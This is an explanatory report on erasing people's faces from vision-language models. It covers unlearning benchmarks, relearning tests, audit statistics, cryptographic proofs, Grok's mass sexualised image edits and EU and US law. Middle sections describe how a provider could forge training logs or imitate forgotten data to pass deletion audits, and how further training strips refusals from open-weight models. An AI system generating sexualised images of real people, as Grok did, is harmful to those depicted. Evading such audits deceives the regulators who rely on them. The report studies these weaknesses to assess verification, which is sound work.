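Gradient ascent got a perfect forgetting score because the model no longer named anyone. MMUnlearner scored equally well on open questions, but the model still confirmed the men's names in 41% of cases. With SLUG, the model named 4.3% of the forgotten people when the prompt was "What's the name of the person in this image?" and 25.3% when it was "Please identify the person in the image".

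The results with hints are harder to interpret. The hints also helped the unedited model, and "veteran football coach" leaves few candidates for a photograph of an elderly British man. A model with no representation of Ferguson's face might still output his name. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same hint with photographs of unfamiliar men of his age and counting how often the model's output was "Ferguson".

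### Retraining on the forgotten photographs

Lin and colleagues also ran a relearning test, in which they briefly trained the edited models on some of the forgotten men's photographs, using answers from the original model. The full set had about 1,200 photographs, so 1% is about a dozen. The table shows how often the models then named the three men in the test photographs.

| Method | No retraining | 1% of the photographs | 10% | 25% | 100% |
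|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 86.0% |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 86.3% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 87.0% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

Lin and colleagues call MMUnlearner the most robust method and say that its forgetting declines significantly only after retraining on half of the photographs, but their appendix shows a large decline after retraining on a quarter. Slow relearning can also be a sign of damage. By the appendix's figures, gradient ascent resisted relearning slightly better than MMUnlearner, but only because it had broken the model, which still named the people it was meant to remember only 0.3% of the time after retraining on 10% of the photographs.

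Fast relearning is just as ambiguous, because any capable model can learn three new faces. What matters is how much faster the edited model learns them than a model that never knew the men:

$$\text{leftover}(n)=a_{\text{edited}}(n)-a_{\text{never knew}}(n)$$

Here a(n) is the share of test photographs that a model names correctly after training on n examples. HFRU scored 96.7% after training on about 300 photographs that carried only three names. If a model that had never known the men reached 95% after the same training, less than two points of HFRU's score would come from knowledge that the removal had left behind. If it reached 20%, most of the score would. Lin and colleagues had no such model, so their results don't show how much knowledge remained after HFRU.

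Their results for SLUG are more informative because they include seven people the model was supposed to remember. SLUG had cut recognition of these seven to 21.3%. Retraining on a dozen photographs of the three men the model was supposed to forget, Ferguson, Christie and Osborne, raised that figure to 82.0%, although none of the photographs showed the seven. The model can't have learned the seven people's names from that training, so it must still have held them. This probably also explains much of its recovery in recognizing the three men.

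Researchers could approximate the missing control without retraining Qwen from scratch. They could pick three public figures whom the original model could not name, train that model on the same number of their photographs, and compare the learning curves. The match would be imperfect because the edit may have made the model better or worse at learning faces. Pham and colleagues used a similar control for image generators.

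Training on unrelated pictures avoids the problem, because such pictures can't teach a model anyone's face. Lin and colleagues also tried this and concluded that it did not bring forgotten knowledge back. That is broadly true of the open questions, but after training on 200 unrelated pictures, the HFRU model confirmed the forgotten men's names in 52.3% of yes-or-no questions, up from 4.0%. Either the edit had hidden knowledge that the extra training exposed, or the model had become more likely to say "yes" in general. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the right answer was always "yes", as with the linking questions in IDUnlearn-Bench. Asking the same questions with wrong names would show whether the model says "yes" to those too.

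### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose that a tester asks n independent questions, each with the same probability p of revealing the person. The chance of seeing no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, the tester can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence, which leaves

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model answers 300 test questions without a leak, the 95% upper confidence limit on its leak rate is 0.99%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a leak. A popular service could quickly receive 100,000 such questions, and a leak rate just under 1% would mean nearly 1,000 leaks.

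The limit also applies only to the kinds of questions the tester asked. MMUnlearner's model gave no forgotten name in 300 answers to open questions, so its leak rate on those is probably below 1%. On yes-or-no questions about the same photographs, the leak rate was 41%. Someone trying to identify a person will look for the kind of question that works rather than pick questions at random from the tester's list.

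It is also doubtful that the 300 photographs are independent, because they show only three men and a removal may work better for one of them than for another. For each man, finding no leaks in his 100 photographs gives an upper limit on the leak rate of about 3%. If many of the photographs come from the same few events, the real limit is higher.

### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) distinguishes behavioural checks, like those above, from parametric ones, which examine the model's weights. Someone with access to the weights can look for traces that questioning the model hasn't revealed. But Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that no one can prove from a model's weights which data produced them.

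Their argument starts from how training works. At each step, the developer's program takes a small batch of b examples and moves the weights w according to the average gradient:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell(w_t,x_i)$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is the learning rate. Only the average matters. If two photographs have gradients of 2 and 4 for some weight, and two others have 1 and 5, either pair moves that weight by the same amount.

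To show that it retrained a model without a woman's photographs, a provider could hand over a log of the batch and the weights at every step, and an inspector could recompute some of the steps. A dishonest provider could instead take the log of the original training and replace each batch containing her photographs with one that doesn't but has nearly the same average gradient. The log would then describe a way to reach the unchanged model without her data. Thudi and colleagues forged single steps in the training of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With large batches, the recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by only about one millionth.

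"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is defined by the procedure used, so the provider has to show that it carried the procedure out. This applies even to methods with a mathematical guarantee, since an inspector still has to know that the provider used the method.

The argument concerns proof of how a model was trained, not what the model can reveal. Two models with identical weights will produce the same outputs about the woman, however they were trained. A forged log also shows only that training without her could have led to these weights, whereas the strict standard depends on how likely such training was to produce them. Thudi and colleagues answer that a provider who chooses the batches can manipulate the probabilities too.

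### How a provider could cheat

An inspector who recomputes a training step has to tolerate small discrepancies, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these discrepancies and compared them with the errors in forged steps. Forged steps that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 100 times larger than these discrepancies, and usually at least 10,000 times larger. An inspector who sets the tolerance carefully would catch them.

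The gap narrowed when the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the training used low-precision arithmetic. Some of those forgeries were as close as honest recomputation. This case is more worrying for a person's photographs because OpenAI trained CLIP with batches of 32,768 pairs, and a private individual would rarely appear in one more than once. The right tolerance also depends on the hardware. In one test, recomputing on a different processor gave errors of about 10⁻⁶, so an inspector who had set the tolerance at the 10⁻⁸ typical of a single machine would fail an honest provider.

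*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a provider to cheat that passes verification even when the check allows no tolerance. The provider retrains without the forgotten data but chooses batches that imitate its effect, for example by replacing each forgotten example with the most similar remaining one. Every training step in the log is therefore genuine. The provider's motive would be to keep the accuracy that the forgotten data had provided.

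The same trick defeats a check that people could otherwise run themselves. Before handing over their data, they plant examples with a deliberate error, such as a small mark that always appears with a wrong label. After asking for deletion, they test whether the mark still triggers the error. The imitation model passes because it was never trained on the planted examples.

It is uncertain how much of a person's representation could survive this way. Zhang and colleagues worked with classifiers, in which many examples share each label. But a caption with a rare name has no close substitute unless the provider keeps another captioned photograph of the same person. The attack would probably preserve little about someone with a handful of pictures online, and more about a celebrity with thousands of near-duplicate pictures.

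### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data or weights so the provider can't swap them later. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs for exact unlearning. The provider commits to the training data and to a table of bits that blanks out whatever it has to remove, then proves every step of retraining on the masked data.

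Wang and colleagues have the provider draw its batches with a random function whose output others can check, so that it can't choose convenient ones. They add a proof that flags any remaining example with almost the same gradient as a forgotten one. They leave open what should happen to the flagged examples, because deleting them could violate their owners' rights.

The network in their experiments had four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, so it had fewer than 50 weights. Proving one training step took 0.94 seconds, and the total time grows in proportion to the number of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a larger network, the older image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical. It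 adds that earlier proofs could be valid even if the model still held the information it was meant to forget, for the reason Zhang and colleagues gave.

Liang and colleagues' method avoids the computation needed to prove how a model was trained. The provider commits to the finished weights before an auditor reveals the test material, so the provider can't tune the model to pass. The provider then proves the committed model's score. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use this method to measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence containing a woman's address. But it is still a behavioural test, with the limits of any finite list of questions, and the experiments covered only text models.

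A provider could also pass an audit with one model and serve another to the public. *Sable* (2026) addresses this with proofs that a particular answer came from the weights the provider committed to. According to the paper, earlier systems could produce such proofs for models of up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per answer, which is far too slow for ordinary conversation but may be fast enough for spot checks.

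### Who could check what

The person concerned usually has access only to the public service. She can ask about her own photographs and her name, with different wordings and hints. If the model repeatedly gives a correct answer that it doesn't give for strangers, that would refute a claim of erasure. Answers that reveal nothing about her can't confirm the claim, because she can't tell whether the provider changed the weights or added a filter. If the service reveals similarity scores, she can also run the identity inference test.

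The provider has the weights, the training data and the code. It can switch off its filters, run relearning tests, and train a new classifier on the image encoder's output to see whether it can still pick out her face. It could also set up a control by including invented people in the training data from the start and keeping a matching group out. After removing the first group from the model, it could test whether the model relearns them faster than it learns the second. This would measure how well the removal method works for people with similar amounts of data, but not whether it worked for her. Outsiders would also have to trust the results the provider reported.

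A regulator could demand the same access and choose the tests itself. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator whom users trust could handle verification for them. The regulator could make the provider commit to the model's weights before seeing the test questions, recompute randomly chosen steps from the training log on the original hardware, and spot-check that the public service runs the audited model. It can't yet get a cryptographic proof that a provider retrained a large model without someone's data. Even if it could, the proof would cover only the files on the deletion list, not photographs of that person that nobody had found.

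## What harms would erasure prevent, and what does the law require?

Erasing a person from a vision-language model would protect her only from harms that depend on what the model has learned. Even if a provider erased a woman completely, a stranger with her photograph could still upload it to a face search engine such as PimEyes, which compares the face with faces collected from the web and returns the pages where it finds a match. The search engine needs only one stored picture of her to find a match, and the matching page may well give her name.

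### Naming a stranger

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes, a face search engine. Their program found faces in the video, sent them to PimEyes and had a language model pick out names from the resulting pages. It then looked up each name in public directories to find an address. The language model only processed text that the search had found, so erasing a passer-by from its weights would not have protected her. Erasure also would not protect her from a chatbot that can search the web.

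Erasure helps when the model supplies the name itself. This mostly concerns people with many captioned photographs online, judging by Webster and Furon's extraction rates. Some of them, such as film stars, lose little when a model names them in a picture. Those with most to gain are probably people who were in the news years ago, such as the victim of a notorious crime, and who now expect strangers not to recognise them. A face search engine can identify them too, but a regulator can order its operator to delete entries from the gallery. In October 2022, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined the face search company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in France.

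### True and false facts

A model that recognises a face can also link it to facts about the person, such as a home town or an old conviction. If the facts are true and the user has only a photograph, the harm depends on what the model has stored. A user who knows the person's name can often find the same facts with a web search.

Erasure might not prevent a model from making false claims about a person. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as the convicted murderer of two of his children. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, notes that the story was invented but included the man's full name and details resembling his real life. The training data presumably contained no passage about such murders to remove. Erasing what the model had learned about him might have removed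 the true details that made the story convincing, but it could also have left more gaps for the model to fill with invented details.

Several of the removal methods described earlier, including PAVA, leave a model giving false answers about the people it was made to forget. A real person could object to this as well, because the EU's data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

### The pictures Grok made

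The largest documented case of 2026 involved an image-editing feature added on 29 December 2025 to Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. Firstpost (2026) reported that users uploaded photographs of strangers and celebrities and had Grok undress them. According to The New York Times (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before Musk's posts drew attention to the feature.

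Estimates of how many images were sexualised vary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder, it counted 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million in 11 days. Its definition included people in swimwear. The New York Times counted only images of women and reached a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million, according to heise online's *Analyses*. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted about 6,700 suggestive or nudified images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

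The nonprofit also judged that 101 images in its sample probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000 images. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and classification mistakes widen it. The nonprofit looked at the finished images rather than the requests, so its totals include an unknown number of images of people who don't exist.

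The sample included public figures, and Grok may have learned to represent some of their faces. But the sample also included an altered selfie of a schoolgirl, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Her selfie supplied everything the image editor needed, so erasing her from the model, if it had ever learned her face, would not have prevented the altered image.

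X responded by first restricting image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The separate Grok app continued to do so, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Where this limit on requests worked, it protected everyone, including people the model had never encountered. Removing the model's ability to draw naked bodies would have had a similar reach. Erasing specific people from the model would protect only those people, and only from users who typed their names.

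| Misuse | Where the identity comes from | Effect of erasing the person from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Face search engine, or camera glasses linked to one | Gallery of web photographs | None |
| Chatbot that names a face unaided | The model's weights | Prevents it |
| Chatbot that invents a crime | Guesswork, sometimes mixed with stored facts | Uncertain |
| Image generator given a name | The model's weights | Prevents a likeness |
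| Image editor given a photograph | The photograph | None |

Fakes meant to deceive, such as a picture of a minister taking a bribe, can come from either of the last two routes. Erasure would make them harder to produce from the minister's name alone, but anyone can find a photograph of the minister to use instead.

### Refusals and filters

The large providers mostly deal with these risks through rules about what a model may answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4V, its first widely available model that accepted images, refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. That rate applies only to the requests OpenAI tried. Webster and Furon later got names from GPT-4o by asking indirectly.

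In 2024, Anthropic's published instructions for Claude required it to behave as if it could not recognise faces. Claude could discuss a person the user had named, but could not confirm that the picture showed that person. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Google's policy of December 2024 bars using biometric data without legally required consent. Such usage policies bind users and don't always stop a model from answering. In the DiCaprio experiment described earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro offered names for the people in the photograph when researchers asked.

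In March 2025, OpenAI loosened its rules on depicting people by letting GPT-4o generate pictures of adult public figures, with an opt-out for any who objected. In October 2025, it blocked its video generator Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about users' videos. Neither the opt-out nor the block required OpenAI to change what the models had learned.

Filters can also block the wrong people. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT also stopped at the names of an Australian mayor and an American law professor whom it had earlier falsely accused. Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. Filtering by face would avoid that, but the provider would have to store a description of each protected face.

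For a model that runs only on a company's own servers, a filter still has advantages over unlearning. The company can add it within hours, correct it if it was a mistake, and apply it to uploaded photographs as well as typed names. The filter also leaves the model's information about other people intact. Erasure would add protection against a user who gets around the filter, a thief who copies the weights, or an employee who misuses them.

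Filters and learned refusals offer less protection in an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Users can remove a filter along with the software around the model, and a short round of further training can weaken the refusals. An edit to the weights is included in every later download, but the provider has to make it before release because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Further training may also undo an edit that only suppresses the information.

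Blind people have reason to object to the broadest safeguards. In 2023, OpenAI tested its image model with Be My Eyes, an app that describes a user's surroundings. When the app began to obscure faces for privacy, Jonathan Mosen, a blind user, told The New York Times that he should have access to the same information as a sighted person. A model that refused to name people could still describe a stranger's hair and expression, but a model whose encoder had lost the ability to distinguish faces might not be able to.

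Recognising friends is also useful to blind people, and it doesn't require general knowledge of who people are. Microsoft's Seeing AI app lets users add photographs of people they know. The app then works like a small face recognition gallery, and the user can delete anyone from it.

### Does a model contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 17 lets them have this data erased on certain grounds. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* lists withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data that the holder no longer needs. Whether someone can use this right against a trained model depends on whether its weights count as personal data.

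Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Biometric data falls under these rules only when someone processes it to uniquely identify a person. A face search engine such as PimEyes clearly does this. The developer of a model that matches images with text, such as CLIP, could argue that it never meant to identify anyone and that the link between a face and a name was a by-product. On that reading, Article 9 would cover a face in PimEyes's gallery but perhaps not the same face in CLIP's weights, even if both lead to the right name.

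In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considered when a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that training always turns personal data into something impersonal. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form quite unlike the original text or picture. A model designed to supply facts about people in its training data can't be anonymous. For any other model trained on personal data, two things must both be very unlikely:

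- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and
- that a user's queries would bring out such data, on purpose or by accident.

When deciding whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider every means of identifying people that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It is therefore hard to call a model anonymous just because it has an output filter, which the provider can switch off. By the same test, openly available CLIP models that can be used to name thousands of people from photographs are probably not anonymous.

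The provider has to supply evidence of anonymity, and the EDPB states that merely asserting it is not enough. A provider who claims to have erased someone would therefore have to demonstrate the erasure, which is difficult for a large model because verification is limited.

### Hamburg's contrary view

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had reached the opposite conclusion five months earlier. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. Before a model processes the name Mia Müller, for example, a program splits it into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns in training how likely such fragments are to follow one another in different contexts. The EU's Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data because they point to a particular person. The commissioner contends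 that neither the fragments nor the learned probabilities point to anyone in this way.

If this is right, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully. The commissioner accepts that attackers have recovered training data from some models but doubts that this changes the legal position. Under EU law, a means of identification counts only if it is legal and takes reasonable effort. Extraction attacks require expertise, and attackers need the training data to check the results, which developers rarely publish.

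Hamburg's argument is about text, and it fits vision-language models poorly. A matching model that correctly matches an actress's face to her name has learned the kind of targeted association that the commissioner finds missing from language models. Webster and Furon could also check their results without the training data, because they had photographs of people whose names they knew. Hamburg's reasoning is more convincing for a person whose face the model represents only with features shared by thousands of others. The same weights might therefore hold personal data about only some of the people they can represent.

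Other regulators are closer to the EDPB. BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection commissioner, stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, and opened a consultation on how to respond. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, the French regulator CNIL applies the right to erasure to any model that isn't anonymous, but asks for "realistic and proportionate solutions". The EDPB's opinion leaves regulators much room to differ. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion.

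### Rulings and proposals since then

The Court of Justice had not ruled on AI models when Hamburg's paper appeared. In September 2025, the court held in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can decode it but not for a recipient that can't. A provider might use this ruling to argue that a model is anonymous for some customers.

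Two copyright cases came closer to the technical question of whether a model stores its training data. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model doesn't store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised, since simple prompts made the models reproduce them. These were first-instance decisions about copyright, and neither settles what counts as personal data. But the Munich court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's weights retain nothing specific from its training data.

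The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. In one recital, quoted in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, the Commission accepts that a model may retain personal data. The proposed Article 9(5), reprinted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), would require a company that finds special categories of data in a model to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's main example of disproportionate effort, quoted by Pinsent Masons, is re-engineering the model to remove memorised data.

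On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their own position in the Council. Their text has a similar fallback for cases where deletion is technically impossible, as Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). They also decided to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

If either version became law, the GDPR would expressly allow suppression as a substitute for erasure. Providers would often be able to use this option, because current erasure methods either leave information behind or damage other knowledge. It would be harder for a company that publishes its weights, since doing so makes any personal data they contain available to third parties. The rule would also cover only special categories of data, so it would apply to a caption that revealed someone's religion but not to one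 that gave only her name and job.

The member states' text would also let companies use personal data to develop or run AI without asking for consent, by relying on their "legitimate interest". Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls this "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026), and the group argues that the clause adds no real safeguards. On Cornelißen's less drastic reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could still object. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament probably won't settle its position before February 2027.

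### Orders to delete

American regulators have ordered companies to delete entire models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum had misled customers about how it used their photos and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos, the face embeddings of customers who had not agreed to their use, and every model it developed with customers' photos. In 2023, the commission imposed a similar requirement on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

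Such an order avoids most of the technical difficulties, because nobody has to find what the weights encode about one person or prove that it has been removed. It is also drastic. Everalbum's models did little besides recognise faces, but deleting a general chatbot because of one person's photographs would take it away from everyone who uses it.

EU regulators have the same power. The EDPB notes that they can order a company to erase part of its training data or, if that is impossible, all of it or the model itself. They have to consider whether the order is proportionate, including what it would cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. In the same opinion, the EDPB lists techniques that "remove or suppress personal data" after training among the voluntary steps that can help justify a company's use of such data, but it doesn't say that suppression would satisfy a request under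 Article 17.

No regulator or court appears to have ordered a developer to remove one named person from a model's weights. The Norwegian complaint comes closest, because noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false story and retrain the model to stop such errors. Jansen notes that Ireland's regulator now has the case. In 2023, Italy's regulator demanded that OpenAI give people a way to have false information corrected or erased (ITPro, *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand*). The Italian regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign, according to Chiara (2025). OpenAI said it would appeal.

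### Laws against sexual fakes

Legislators have dealt with sexual fakes by regulating what people publish and which products companies sell. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It places no duty on the developer of the model that made the image.

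The EU has gone further. In May 2026, after the outrage over Grok, its institutions agreed to ban AI systems that produce sexualised deepfakes, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The ban is part of an amendment to the EU's AI Act. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Companies may not sell a system made to produce sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. They also may not sell a general system without reasonable safety measures against such use, as Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) sets out. The ban also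 covers "deployers", which in the AI Act means organisations and professionals who use a system. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate at home isn't a deployer, so that case is still left to national criminal law.

These terms don't require a company to remove anyone's identity from a model. A provider could comply by blocking requests and checking the results, or by keeping sexual images out of the training data. It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight generators. Regulators will have to decide whether a filter is a reasonable safety measure if users can remove it in a few minutes. Removing the model's ability to draw nudity would be easier to defend, provided further training didn't restore it.

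### The case against removing public figures

Most of the experiments in this field remove celebrities and politicians, who often have the weakest claim to be forgotten. Article 17 makes exceptions where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information, or for historical research. In 2014, the Court of Justice gave people the right to have Google drop certain results from searches for their names, but held that a person's role in public life can outweigh that right.

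Removing a search result also has less effect than erasing someone from a model would, because the page stays online and other searches still lead to it. A model that has lost all knowledge of a former minister can't identify him beside the president in a news photograph, and it may give a wrong account of a scandal he took part in. Politicians with something to hide have more reason than others to request this kind of erasure. Readers might not notice the omission, particularly if the model was trained to give him another name. Blind readers would be affected most, because sighted readers can still recognise him.

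His removal could also make the model misidentify people close to him, as happened with Melania Trump.

Public figures have a strong claim against sexual fakes and, in many cases, against pictures meant to deceive. A provider could meet that claim by stopping its image generator from producing a senator's likeness, while leaving her voting record in the language model. But this would also prevent caricatures of her, so an opt-out like OpenAI's lets politicians block satire as well as abuse.

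Someone also has to decide who counts as a public figure, which can be hard with a crime victim who was in the news without choosing to be, or a retired footballer who has been out of the public eye for decades. For search results, Google makes the first decision. A Milan court ordered it to overhaul its process by 15 November 2026 because its standardised, automated replies fell short of the GDPR, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. AI providers would have to make the same judgements about requests to remove people from their models.
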